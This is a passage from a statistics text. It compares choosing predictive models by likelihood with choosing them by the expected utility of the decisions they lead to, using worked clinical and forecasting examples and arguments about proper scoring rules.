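If a model gives the true probabilities of an outcome, and utility depends only on that outcome and the action, then the expected utilities calculated from the model are correct. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility therefore gives zero regret in every such decision.

If a decision depends on several outcomes together, the model has to get their joint probabilities right. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. Users are of two equally common types. One is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other is the reverse. Either type has a 73 per cent chance of enjoying one of films 3 and 4, and a 50 per cent chance of enjoying the other.

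A model that gives the correct probability for each film separately predicts that a user has a 50 per cent chance of enjoying each of films 1 and 2, and a 62 per cent chance for each of films 3 and 4. A service that ranks films by these probabilities recommends 3 and 4, and about 13 per cent of users enjoy neither. Almost every user would have enjoyed at least one of films 1 and 2. To choose that pair, the service needed to predict how users' tastes for different films are related, which separate forecasts leave out.

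Likelihood also ranks imperfect models correctly when the log score matches the utility. Grünwald and van Ommen give the formula for linear models. If a model assumes normally distributed noise with variance v, then

expected log score = −(expected squared error)/(2v) − ½ ln(2πv).

Among models that share the same v, the one with the higher expected log score has the smaller expected squared error. Someone whose losses are proportional to squared error can therefore choose among them by likelihood. The formula doesn't apply to an average of many such models, so the Bayesian predictions in their experiment could have both a good log score and a large squared error.

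### A limit on regret

For decisions in general, a small KL divergence limits the regret from acting on a model. Wen and colleagues show that if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, this regret is at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the model's divergence from the reference probabilities, here the true ones.

The proof is short. Let Q(a) be the true expected utility of an action a, and P(a) its expected utility according to the model. Call the truly best action b and the action that looks best under the model m. The regret is

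Q(b) − Q(m) = [Q(b) − P(b)] + [P(b) − P(m)] + [P(m) − Q(m)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because under the model m has at least as high an expected utility as b. Each of the other two brackets is the error in the model's estimate of one action's expected utility.

Let T be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the truth give to any event. Neither error can exceed T, so regret is at most 2T. An error equals T if, for example, the action has utility 1 for every outcome whose probability the model overestimates and utility 0 for all the others.

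The last step is Pinsker's inequality, which *Second Order Methods for Bandit Optimization and Control* (2024) states as T ≤ √(KL/2), so 2T is at most √(2 × KL). The same limit holds for average regret and average KL when the forecasts differ from patient to patient, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

The proof holds for any set of available actions and any utilities between 0 and 1. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) restates the result and concludes that a small enough error leads to good decisions whatever the reward. The table applies the result to the four models from the previous section, with a utility of 1 for a correct treatment decision and 0 for a wrong one.

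| | KL divergence | Upper limit on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (whole record) | 1.219 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Model B (whole record) | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| Model C (need for treatment) | 0.023 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Model D (need for treatment) | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Every regret is within its limit, but in both pairs the model with the lower limit has the higher regret. Model A's limit is uninformative because regret on this scale can never exceed 1. If we calculate the KL divergence only for the need for treatment, A's limit falls to zero and the ranking in its pair is correct. But the figures for C and D already cover only the need for treatment, and their ranking is still wrong.

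The guarantee is useful only for models that are very close to the truth. It ensures that regret is at most 0.05 only if the KL divergence is 0.00125 nats or less. As Wen and colleagues note, analysts can estimate a model's log score from a test sample, but to get the KL divergence they also need an estimate of the best achievable score. Comparing two models' likelihoods shows which is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is.

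### What a reversal requires

In the clerk example, a third model could use the clinical sign to predict the need for treatment and the clerk's identity to predict the code. Its expected log score would be −0.493 nats per patient, against −0.861 for B and −1.711 for A. A doctor who used it would make the same decisions as with A. If this model were among the candidates, it would win on likelihood and no reversal would occur. Similarly, a model with D's forecasts for low-risk patients and C's for borderline ones would beat both C and D.

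When the recorded outcome is the target, a reversal can therefore happen only if no candidate does both parts of the job well. The models may be too small or too simple to represent both parts. The clinical sign and the clerk's identity may sit in separate databases that nobody can link. Or the developer may lack the data or computing time to fit the combined model well. More data can help with the last problem, but they can't make a simple model more flexible or supply a measurement that nobody took.

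If the recorded outcome is not the target, a reversal can happen even when one candidate predicts the records perfectly. Suppose the records at the first clinic, where 30 per cent of patients had an infection, come from a laboratory test that misses half of all infections and never gives a false positive. Then 15 per cent of patients have a recorded infection, as that clinic's model A predicted. Model A's KL divergence from the records is zero, so it will beat any model that forecasts the true infection rate, and a larger sample will not change that. But a doctor who treats its forecast as the chance of infection still wrongly leaves every patient untreated.

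## Choosing a model by the expected utility of its decisions

An analyst can compare models by the decisions they lead to instead of by likelihood. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) describes this as two successive choices, in which the analyst picks a model and then takes the action that looks best under it. The model's score is the expected utility of that action.

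### Scoring a model on held-out cases

The simplest version uses cases that the analyst kept back when fitting the models. For each one, the analyst works out which action has the highest expected utility under the model, looks up what actually happened, and records the utility of that action given that outcome. The model's score is the average,

(1/n) × Σ u(a(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of held-out cases, xᵢ is what the doctor knows about patient i before acting, a(xᵢ) is the best action under the model, and yᵢ is the outcome. The analyst does the same for every candidate and picks the one with the highest average.

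In the clerk example, model A used the clinical sign and model B predicted the administrative code. Suppose the clinic holds out 100 patients and counts a correct treatment decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Model B gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of needing treatment, which is exactly the cutoff, so we assume the doctor treats when there is a tie. A typical sample looks like this:

| | With the sign | Without the sign |
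|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Patients who need treatment | 45 | 5 |
| Action under model A | Treat | Wait |
| Correct decisions under A | 45 | 45 |
| Action under model B | Treat | Treat |
| Correct decisions under B | 45 | 5 |

Model A scores 0.9 and model B scores 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the codes, so B's lead of 85 nats on the whole record doesn't affect either score. With 100 patients, the gap between the scores has a sampling error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

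Vehtari and Ojanen prefer a utility designed for the application. They cite work that measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, and a health policy study that put a price on both data collection and errors in predicting deaths. The utility can also include a penalty for using the model. If checking a patient for the clinical sign reduced the utility by half as much as a wrong decision does, model A's score would fall to 0.4, and the clinic would do better to treat everyone without checking.

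This method requires the analyst to know how each action would have turned out, including actions that nobody took. At the clinic this is easy, because a patient either needed treatment or didn't, whatever the doctor decided. Su explicitly assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. This assumption fails for a shop that wants to choose a price. Its records show how many people bought at the price it charged, but not how many would have bought at another price, so it needs an experiment or another model to estimate those sales.

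Scoring models by utility also doesn't correct for records that differ from the target. The laboratory test in the previous section misses half of all infections. On its records, 15 per cent of patients are infected, so waiting appears to lose 7.5 units per patient, when it actually loses 15. Treating loses 10. An analyst who scored models by utility on those records would therefore wrongly choose to wait, as would one who used likelihood.

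### Whose probabilities do the averaging

An analyst who calculates expected utility instead of counting results needs probabilities, which should not come from the model under test. At the first clinic, where the true infection rate was 30 per cent, model A put the rate at 15 per cent and model B put it at 60 per cent. A doctor who relies on model A will wait and expect to lose 7.5 units per patient, while one who relies on model B will treat and expect to lose 10. If we judged each model's advice by its own probabilities, we would pick model A because its expected loss is lower.

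Vehtari and Ojanen therefore use two sets of probabilities. They choose the action using the candidate model's probabilities, then evaluate that action using the analyst's own best beliefs about the future. Following the statisticians Bernardo and Smith, they distinguish three settings, which differ in where the analyst's beliefs come from.

In the M-closed setting, the analyst believes that one of the candidates is true but doesn't know which. The best forecast is then an average of all the candidates' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the clinic thinks that either A or B must be exactly right. After 1,000 patients, the Bayes factor of roughly 10 to the power 48 gives A practically all the weight, so the averaged forecast is 15 per cent. Under that forecast, waiting has a higher expected utility than treating, so the clinic picks A. It has chosen by expected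 utility but still loses 5 units per patient, because the likelihood determined the weights in the average.

Vehtari and Ojanen say that the M-closed view is literally appropriate only when one of the candidates is certain to have produced the data, as in some computer simulations. They add that it can still be reasonable to proceed as if the view were true, because averaging over candidates has often predicted well. The clinic's two candidates are too few and too far from the truth to justify doing so.

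In the M-completed setting, the analyst doesn't believe that any candidate is true, but has a richer model that expresses everything known about the problem. The clinic could use a model that allows any infection rate and learns it from the data. After 1,000 patients this model would put the rate close to 30 per cent, so waiting would have an expected utility of about −15 and treating −10, and B would win. The result depends on the quality of the richer model. An analyst who has one could also simply act on it, and Vehtari and Ojanen see no need to select a smaller model unless it saves money or is easier to explain. (Another use of the richer model is to fit the smaller one to its predictions, which a later section describes.)

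In the M-open setting, the analyst doesn't trust any model to describe future cases, so they use observed cases instead. The simplest way is to average the utility over held-out cases, and cross-validation is another. If 300 of 1,000 held-out patients have an infection, waiting has an average utility of −15 and treating has −10, and nobody has to state a belief about the infection rate. But the held-out patients must resemble those the clinic will treat. If the clinic moves to a town where infections are rarer, the average over the old patients may favour the wrong model.

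den Boer and Sierag (2021), in *Decision-based model selection*, work in something close to the M-completed setting. They assume that a complex model has the right form but that its parameters are uncertain, and ask whether a simpler, wrong model might still lead to better decisions. This can happen because the simple model has fewer parameters to estimate, and because finding the best action under the complex model may be so hard that the analyst has to settle for an approximation.

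Den Boer and Sierag generate new outcomes for the actions in the original data, and use these resampled data sets to estimate which model's decision earns more. Using the fitted complex model to judge both recommended actions would be uninformative, because its own recommendation is by definition the action that looks best under that model.

The paper tests the method on two business problems. In one, a shop had to choose which products to offer. The method did much better than AIC when the simple model was clearly wrong, but AIC did better when the simple model was correct or nearly so. In the other, a seller had to decide how much stock to order, and the comparison with cross-validation came out the same way. The paper concludes that it is hard to call any one selection method the best.

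### When a Bayes factor is enough

Vehtari and Ojanen point out that choosing the model with the highest posterior probability also maximises expected utility, for someone who gains 1 by naming the true model and 0 by naming any other. This utility is peculiar because it doesn't depend on how close a wrong model comes to the truth or on what anyone will do with the model.

Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, ask when a Bayes factor is enough to choose between two actions, where one is better if a hypothesis holds and the other is better if it doesn't. They prove that the Bayes factor is generally a sufficient summary of the data only if the advantage of the better action is constant within each hypothesis.

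The doctor's problem does not meet this condition. Suppose the hypothesis is that the infection rate is below the cutoff of 20 per cent, and the data leave odds of three to one in its favour. If the rate is either 15 or 21 per cent, the average is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 21, or 16.5 per cent, and the doctor should wait. If it is either 15 or 60 per cent, the average is 26.25 per cent, and she should treat. The odds are the same in both cases, but waiting would do more harm in the second if the hypothesis were false.

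Kadane and Dickey conclude that analysts should ask whether it is useful to assume a simplified model rather than whether the model is true, since almost every model in economics is known to be false. They note that this explains why a scientist with one set of data may use a simple model for one purpose and a complex one for another, since her utility changes with the purpose even though her beliefs stay the same.

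### Fitting only the side of the cutoff

So far we have used utility to choose between models that have already been fitted. Elliott and Lieli (2013) also use it to fit a model. A choice between two actions depends only on which side of the cutoff the probability falls, so their method, maximum utility estimation, searches for the parameter values whose recommended actions would have had the highest average utility on the data.

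To see why this can help, suppose a doctor with the original cutoff of 20 per cent sees equal numbers of patients with and without a fever. In truth, 25 per cent of those with a fever and 1 per cent of those without are infected. Her model has one parameter, because it wrongly assumes that a fever exactly doubles the risk.

| | No fever | Fever | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1% | 25% | |
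| Model fitted by likelihood | 9% | 18% | −0.347 |
| Another setting of the same model | 15% | 30% | −0.374 |

With plenty of data, the maximum likelihood estimates converge to 9 and 18 per cent, the best compromise between the two groups. The doctor then treats nobody, and her regret is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5 units, for each patient with a fever. If the model predicted 15 and 30 per cent instead, she would treat only the patients with a fever, which is right for both groups. But the log-likelihood of that setting is lower by 0.027 nats per patient, so the total gap grows with more data.

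Maximum utility estimation would accept any setting that puts the risk without a fever between 10 and 20 per cent, because all such settings lead to the same decisions. The fitted probabilities therefore aren't good estimates of risk, so the doctor shouldn't use them to advise patients or to make a decision with a different cutoff.

Elliott and Lieli tested the method in simulations with two designs, which Su later reused. In one design, a single predictor x runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the probability of the outcome is

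1 / (1 + e^(0.5x − 0.2x³)).

With a cutoff of 0.5, the right action changes at x = −1.58, 0 and 1.58. A logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) with a cubic term can match this probability exactly. The other design has two predictors, each spread evenly between −3.5 and 3.5. Its probability formula is more complicated, and none of the logistic regressions can match it. But with a cutoff of 0.75, the right action still changes only three times as the sum of the predictors rises, so a cubic decision rule can give the right action in every case even though it can't match the probabilities.

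Elliott and Lieli found that maximum utility estimation led to much better decisions than maximum likelihood, especially when the probability model was wrong. Su ran each design 500 times with samples of 500 and 1,000 cases, and measured the utility of the resulting decisions on 5,000 new cases. Maximum likelihood produced the highest utility when the logistic regression had the right form, but usually the lowest when it had the wrong form.

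### Noise and overfitting

The main objection to choosing a model by expected utility is that it wastes data. Two models get different utility scores only on the patients for whom they recommend different actions, so the rest of the sample does not help the analyst choose between them.

Suppose that 98 per cent of patients have a 10 per cent risk of infection and the other 2 per cent have a 30 per cent risk. Model E gives the correct risks, while model F halves them to 5 and 15 per cent. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 20 per cent would treat the high-risk patients if using E, but nobody if using F. E is better on both likelihood and utility, so the only question is how reliably an analyst would find this out.

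With 1,000 held-out patients, F would have the higher log score in only about one sample in a thousand. An analyst who chose by average utility, and tossed a coin to break ties, would choose F in about 17 per cent of samples. Only about 20 of the 1,000 patients affect the utility comparison, and whether six or three of them are infected is largely chance. The log score also uses the other 980, whose risks F gets wrong in the same way. The utility comparison would need about ten times as many patients to be as reliable as the log score here.

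The noise is a bigger problem when there are many candidates. Suppose an analyst tests 20 unrelated models on 100 patients, none better than a coin toss. The best of the 20 will typically get about 59 per cent of the decisions right by chance. Vehtari and Ojanen call this selection-induced bias, and warn that it can also lead the analyst to choose a worse model.

Fitting parameters by utility searches a very large number of candidates, so it overfits too. Elliott and Lieli wrote that both methods tend to overfit, but that the problem seems more severe for maximum utility. Su explains part of the reason. In a well-behaved problem, overfitting of the log likelihood per case shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter. Average utility jumps whenever a patient's prediction crosses the cutoff, and in the worst case its overfitting shrinks only in proportion to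 1/√n, so the same increase in data cuts it by half.

Su's remedy is to fit several families of rules, such as linear, quadratic and cubic ones, and subtract a penalty from each family's average utility before comparing them. One version of the penalty depends only on the sample size, the range of the utilities and the flexibility of the family. It guards against every possible distribution of the data, which makes it very cautious. In the two-predictor design with 1,000 cases and a constant cutoff, the penalty is about 12 units for linear rules and 20 for cubic ones, on a scale where even someone who knew the true probabilities couldn't earn more than 10. The method never chose the cubic family in 500 runs of that design, although only the cubic family could get all the decisions right.

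Other versions estimate the penalty from the data. For example, the analyst can split the sample in half and look for the rule in a family whose average utility differs most between the halves. Both halves come from the same population, so a family with a rule that does very well on one half and badly on the other is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data, and it gets a large penalty.

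With these penalties, Su's method led to better decisions than AIC, BIC and another common form of penalised likelihood in the design where the logistic regression was wrong. Doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 cases improved Su's method but not the likelihood methods. In the design where the logistic regression was right, AIC and BIC did better. Su also compared the method with ten-fold cross-validation of utility. Cross-validation chose the cubic family more often, but the data-based penalties gave higher utility, presumably because a correct family is of little use without enough data to fit it well. These are small artificial problems with one or two predictors, so they are better evidence of when each method has an advantage than of how large that advantage is in practice.

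### Fit and value in practice

According to den Boer and Sierag, Feldman and colleagues (2019) compared two models for choosing which products a large online marketplace should display. One was the marketplace's machine-learning model, and the other was a multinomial logit model, a much simpler standard formula for how customers choose from a set of products. Both used the same information about customers and products. The simple model predicted purchases less well but brought in significantly more revenue per visit. The comparison measured the combined effect of predicting purchases and choosing the display, so part of the gain may have come from the simple model being easier to optimise.

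In engineering, *Bayesian decision-theoretic model selection for monitored systems* (Kamariotis and Chatzi, 2023) compares two models of a small mass that vibrates inside a heavier frame when a hammer strikes the frame. The simpler model describes only the small mass and has three uncertain parameters, while the more detailed one describes both masses and has six. The first task was to reproduce how strongly the small mass vibrates at each frequency, and the utility fell as the error grew. The simpler model had the higher expected utility, 0.852 compared with 0.684.

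Kamariotis and Chatzi then considered a different task, identifying the frequencies at which the system naturally vibrates. The measurements show two peaks, and the simple model can produce only one, so they judged the detailed model better, though they didn't calculate its utility. Their figures for the first task need some caution because the simple model received the measured motion of the frame as an input, while the detailed one had to predict that motion from the hammer blow. They also scored both models on the same measurements they had used to fit them, so neither figure shows how well the models would do on a new experiment.

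Doctors often disagree about how bad a needless treatment is, which makes it hard to settle on one utility. Medical researchers deal with this by calculating a model's net benefit at a range of cutoffs. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, show how the measure, which they credit to Vickers and Elkin, follows from the utilities of treating and not treating. Averaged over a group of patients, it is

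net benefit = T − N × cutoff / (1 − cutoff),

where T is the share of all patients who get treatment they need, and N is the share who get treatment they don't need. The fraction on the right is the harm of a needless treatment divided by the benefit of a necessary one. With the clinic's original cutoff of 0.2 it is a quarter, so one necessary treatment is worth as much as four needless ones cost.

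A decision curve plots net benefit against the cutoff. The table gives some points on the curves of models C and D. Model C put the low-risk patients at 0.05 instead of 0.001, and model D put the borderline ones at 0.45 instead of 0.55.

| Cutoff | Model C | Model D | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.261 |
| 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 | −0.449 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.811 |

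The two models differ in expected utility only at cutoffs between 0.001 and 0.05, where D is better, and between 0.45 and 0.55, where C is better. A clinic that knows its cutoff lies between 0.1 and 0.4 can use either one, even though D's log likelihood is higher by 13 nats per 1,000 patients.

Decision curves can also show whether a new measurement is worth having. Suppose that a blood test allowed model C to correct its forecast for the low-risk patients from 0.05 to 0.001. The model's log likelihood would rise by about 23 nats per 1,000 patients, a Bayes factor of around ten billion in favour of including the test. But at any cutoff above 0.05 the net benefit would not change, because no patient would be treated differently. If the test cost anything, a clinic with such a cutoff would be better off without it.

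### Fitting by likelihood and selecting by utility

A common compromise is to fit each candidate by likelihood and then choose among the fitted models by the utility of their decisions on held-out cases. Fitting searches over many parameter values, so it benefits most from a score that uses all the data. The final choice is between a few models, so noise in the utility scores does less harm. With enough held-out patients, this method picks A over B in the clerk example, and C over D at a cutoff of 0.5.

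The number of patients needed depends on how much the models' decisions differ. For A and B, 100 is plenty. C is expected to make only 5 more correct decisions than D per 100 patients, so D would still make more correct decisions in about a fifth of samples of that size. With 1,000 patients, this would happen in about 1 per cent of samples.

The compromise fails when fitting by likelihood puts every candidate's estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff. The doctor whose model assumed that a fever doubles the risk would have no better model to select. She could add a candidate that estimates the risk separately for patients with and without a fever, and fitting it by likelihood would then give correct estimates. If she can't find a candidate with a suitable form, she has to fit by utility as well and accept the extra noise.

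A model with the right form can also lead to the wrong action if the doctor ignores uncertainty about its parameters. Suppose a logistic regression leaves it equally likely that a patient's risk is 5 or 45 per cent. Her average risk is 25 per cent, so with a cutoff of 20 per cent the doctor should treat her. Many clinical models instead report the risk at a single best estimate of the parameters. If that estimate lies midway between the two possibilities on the log-odds scale, the reported risk is 17 per cent, and the doctor does not treat her. Sadatsafavi and Riley show that doctors should use the average risk to maximize expected utility. In their simulations with small and medium samples, using the average improved clinical utility by as much as a noticeably larger sample would have.

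Selecting by utility also ties the choice to one decision. If a safer treatment later lowers the cutoff, the analyst has to repeat the comparison with the new utility. This is one reason many statisticians prefer the log score when they don't know which decisions a model will inform.

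## The case for the log score when the decision is not known

The methods in the previous section all need a utility. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, points out that a scientist planning an experiment usually has no clear idea of the utility of the results and cannot reasonably be expected to have one. A weather service is in a similar position, because farmers, pilots and flood wardens use the same forecast with different cutoffs.

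Someone who builds a model for unknown users can defend the log score as follows. True probabilities lead to zero regret for every user, so the modeller should get as close to them as possible. The log score is the right measure of closeness because only it has certain properties that a good measure should have. It also uses data efficiently: if the model has the right form, no method gives noticeably more precise estimates than maximum likelihood in large samples, whereas utility scores can be very noisy. Even *More accurate models can be worse* accepts part of this, noting that developers often can't work out how a change to a model would affect an agent's success, and that an agent wastes information if it doesn't learn from everything it observes.

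The argument is convincing if one of the candidate models is right or nearly right. If they are all wrong, the argument depends on whether the log score is the right way to measure closeness to the truth.

### Scoring only what happened

Bernardo imagines someone whose only decision is which probabilities to report, and asks what utility could reward the report. He requires it to be proper, smooth and local, so that the reward depends only on the probability given to what happened. The only utilities that qualify have the form

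A × log q(x) + B(x),

where q(x) is the probability reported for the outcome x that occurred, and A is a positive constant. B can depend on the outcome but not on the report, so it doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof for three outcomes, which he credits to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). Suppose a forecaster scores f(q) when the outcome that occurs is one to which she gave probability q. If she reports the true probabilities and then moves a tiny amount from outcome 1 to outcome 2, her expected score changes at the rate

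p₂ × f′(p₂) − p₁ × f′(p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true probabilities and f′ is the slope of f. Honesty is the best policy under a proper score, so this rate must be zero. Since that holds whatever p₁ and p₂ are, p × f′(p) is the same number for every p, and only a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant, has that property. McCutcheon also proves that the result holds without assuming smoothness.

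Bernardo's result holds only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local. That includes the Brier score, a proper score that penalises the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score when a doctor forecasts only whether patients need treatment.

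McCutcheon's best argument for locality involves an experiment where someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. Both the coin and the die may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. The Brier penalty, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice. Amy can fairly complain that she lost because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Under the log score they tie, because they gave heads the same probability.

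This is a good reason to use a local score if we want to know who forecasts better, but it is less convincing if we care about the results of acting on the forecasts. Suppose that before the toss someone sells tickets for 18 cents that pay a dollar if the coin lands tails and the die then shows a number other than six. Amy values a ticket at 20 cents and buys one, while Beatrice values it at 15 cents and doesn't. If the coin lands heads, Amy loses 18 cents because of her opinion about the die. The probabilities people give to things that don't happen can affect utility, because they influence what people do.

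Two forecasts can get the same log score even when the choice between them has serious consequences. Suppose a river may stay low, flood moderately or flood severely, and a town evacuates if the chance of any flood is above 0.5. One forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If a moderate flood follows, both score ln 0.3, or −1.20 nats, but only the second forecast would have led the town to evacuate. Over many years their average scores would differ, but those averages rank forecasters by KL divergence, and that ranking may still be wrong for the town's decision.

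Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, argues that locality has the practical advantage of making a score easier to understand, because a simple chart can show the score for each probability. But locality is harder to motivate than properness, according to an online exposition that shares Bernardo's title. If we relax locality slightly, the log score is no longer the only option. For continuous outcomes, *Proper local scoring rules* describes a large class of proper scores that also depend on how steeply the forecast density rises or falls at the observed value.

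### Whitmeyer's axioms

Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, arrives at the log score without assuming that models should receive scores at all. He considers a rule that takes the true distribution of outcomes and a list of models, and returns the models worth keeping. He wants the rule to satisfy three axioms:

- If the rule keeps at least one of two models when others are available, removing the others does not change which of the two it keeps.
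- If one of two models is exactly right and the other is not, the rule keeps only the right one.
- Extra observations do not change the choice if all the models predict them alike, given the original outcome.

Whitmeyer adds a continuity condition and proves that the only rule satisfying all of these conditions is to keep the models with the highest expected log likelihood.

The last axiom, which he calls irrelevant feedback, excludes many other rules. Suppose an extra observation s accompanies the outcome d, and every model gives it the same probability r(s | d). By the chain rule, the log score of a model p becomes log p(d) + log r(s | d). The added term is the same for every model, so the differences between their scores don't change.

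Whitmeyer gives an example of a rule that fails this test. The rule scores a model by its Hellinger affinity, the sum over outcomes of √(true probability × model's probability). This sum is 1 for a perfect model and lower for any other. In the example, two outcomes each occur half the time, and a third never occurs. Model 1 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and model 2 gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Whitmeyer then adds a report that always reads "pass". Both models give "pass" a probability of 0.81 after the first outcome, 0.04 after the second and 0.5 after the third.

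| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger affinity without the report | 0.671 | 0.704 |
| Hellinger affinity with the report | 0.447 | 0.362 |
| Expected log score without the report | −1.61 | −1.41 |
| Expected log score with the report | −3.32 | −3.12 |

The models agree completely about the report, yet it reverses their ranking by Hellinger affinity. It lowers both log scores by 1.71 nats, so model 2 stays ahead by log score. The axiom therefore seems reasonable and counts in favour of the log score.

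Whitmeyer illustrates the axiom with a firm that compares models of demand. Each sales figure comes with an administrative report that has no effect on profits, like the clerks' codes at the clinic. But the axiom covers such a report only if all the models predict it alike, because "irrelevant" here means that the observation doesn't help to distinguish the models, not that it has no effect on the decision. Models A and B predict the codes differently, so the axiom doesn't prevent Whitmeyer's rule from switching from A to B when we add the codes to the data, and the rule does switch.

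A stronger axiom, under which no extra observation could change the choice, would contradict the axiom about exact fit. Suppose we treat the need for treatment as the original outcome and the code as the extra observation. Model A is exactly right about the need for treatment, so the rule must keep only A. If we treat the code as the original outcome, the rule must keep only B, because B is exactly right about the codes. The full record is the same either way, so the rule would have to make both choices at once. A rule can ignore the codes only if someone specifies which part of the record is the target.

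The exact-fit axiom also assumes more than it appears to. Whitmeyer applies it even to a firm that can charge only one price and gains nothing no matter what it sells. Choosing models by expected utility violates the axiom in this case, because all models lead to the same action and so tie. Someone who wants a model only for making decisions has no reason to break that tie.

Whitmeyer's main theorem adds a choice of action. The firm picks the prices that look most profitable under the models it keeps, and keeps the models that best predict sales at those prices. Economists call this combination a Berk–Nash equilibrium. One of the theorem's axioms is that halving all the payoffs shouldn't change a selection, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. Repeated halving brings the payoffs as close to zero as we like, so by continuity the firm can keep only models that it would also keep if nothing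 were at stake.

### The decisions that the log score assumes

A user who doesn't know which decision she will face can still consider which are likely. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of someone who thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent. She may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet. She can value her forecast by averaging the losses it would cause over all the decisions she might face.

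*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows that averaging over decisions in this way always produces a proper score. Conversely, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of losses from decisions with different cutoffs.

To see how this works, take a treatment decision with cutoff c, and choose the units so that treating a patient needlessly loses c and failing to treat one in need loses 1 − c. A doctor whose forecast is x treats at every cutoff below x. If the patient needs treatment, she goes wrong at cutoffs above x, and otherwise at cutoffs below x. If w(c) is the weight on cutoff c, the total penalties are

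treatment needed: ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from x to 1

treatment not needed: ∫ c × w(c) dc, from 0 to x.

With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integral is −ln x and the second is −ln(1 − x), which is the log score with its sign flipped. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that with w(c) = 2 at every cutoff, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score.

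*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains how to find the weights for any smooth proper score. Such a score has one penalty for when the event happens and another for when it doesn't. When the true probability is t, the expected penalty must be lowest at a forecast of t, so a small change in the forecast near t must change the two penalties by amounts that cancel on average. The changes therefore have opposite signs, and their sizes are in the ratio 1 − t to t. Dividing those sizes by 1 − t and t respectively gives the same number, which is the weight at cutoff t.

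| Cutoff | Weight in the log score | Weight in the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 2 |

The weights are symmetric, so a cutoff of 0.99 has the same weight as one of 0.01. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the log score as spreading its weight evenly over the log-odds of the cutoff. Odds from 1:10 to 1:100 therefore have as much weight as odds from 1:100 to 1:1,000. The log score still assumes a particular mixture of decisions, and gives most weight to those where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

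This explains why model D beat model C on likelihood. The table shows the group of patients that each model got wrong.

| | C, low-risk patients | D, borderline patients |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cutoffs at which the action is wrong | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Expected Brier score lost | 0.0024 | 0.0100 |
| Expected log score lost | 0.046 | 0.020 |

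The Brier score gives every cutoff the same weight, so it ranks C above D. The log score gives about ten times as much weight to the first range of cutoffs as to the second, although the first range is only half as wide. D won because the log score puts heavy weight on cutoffs of a few per cent or less, but the doctor's cutoff was 0.5.

*A Consequentialist Critique* notes that this emphasis may be desirable when one type of error is much worse than the other. A cutoff of 0.001 suits a decision where missing a case is 999 times as bad as a needless treatment, as it might be for a cheap drug that prevents a fatal disease. But a clinic that expects cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.9 should prefer C, since C's errors would never change the clinic's decisions. Levinstein concludes that which proper score to use depends on the decisions someone expects to face.

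The same weights underlie an old dispute about very small probabilities. According to McCutcheon, the economist Selten complained that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an improbable event impossible, because the penalty is infinite if the event occurs. Selten also thought the score too sensitive to the difference between probabilities such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, since there is usually no good theoretical reason to choose one over the other. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 28 nats, even for a one-in-a-trillion event, and that someone who gave an event zero probability would accept and lose any number of bets against it. The betting argument applies to someone who has to accept bets at extreme odds, which most forecasters never have to do.

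Schervish's theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, but we can apply it to a whole record by splitting it into yes-or-no questions. At the clinic, we could ask whether the patient needs treatment, then whether the code is the first one, then, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. The log scores of the answers add up to the log score of the record, and each of those scores is an average over decisions, weighted the same way. Choosing a model by its likelihood on whole records therefore amounts to assuming that the doctor will also bet on the administrative codes, and Model B won because it would do very well on those bets.

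### Does a better fit help on average across goals?

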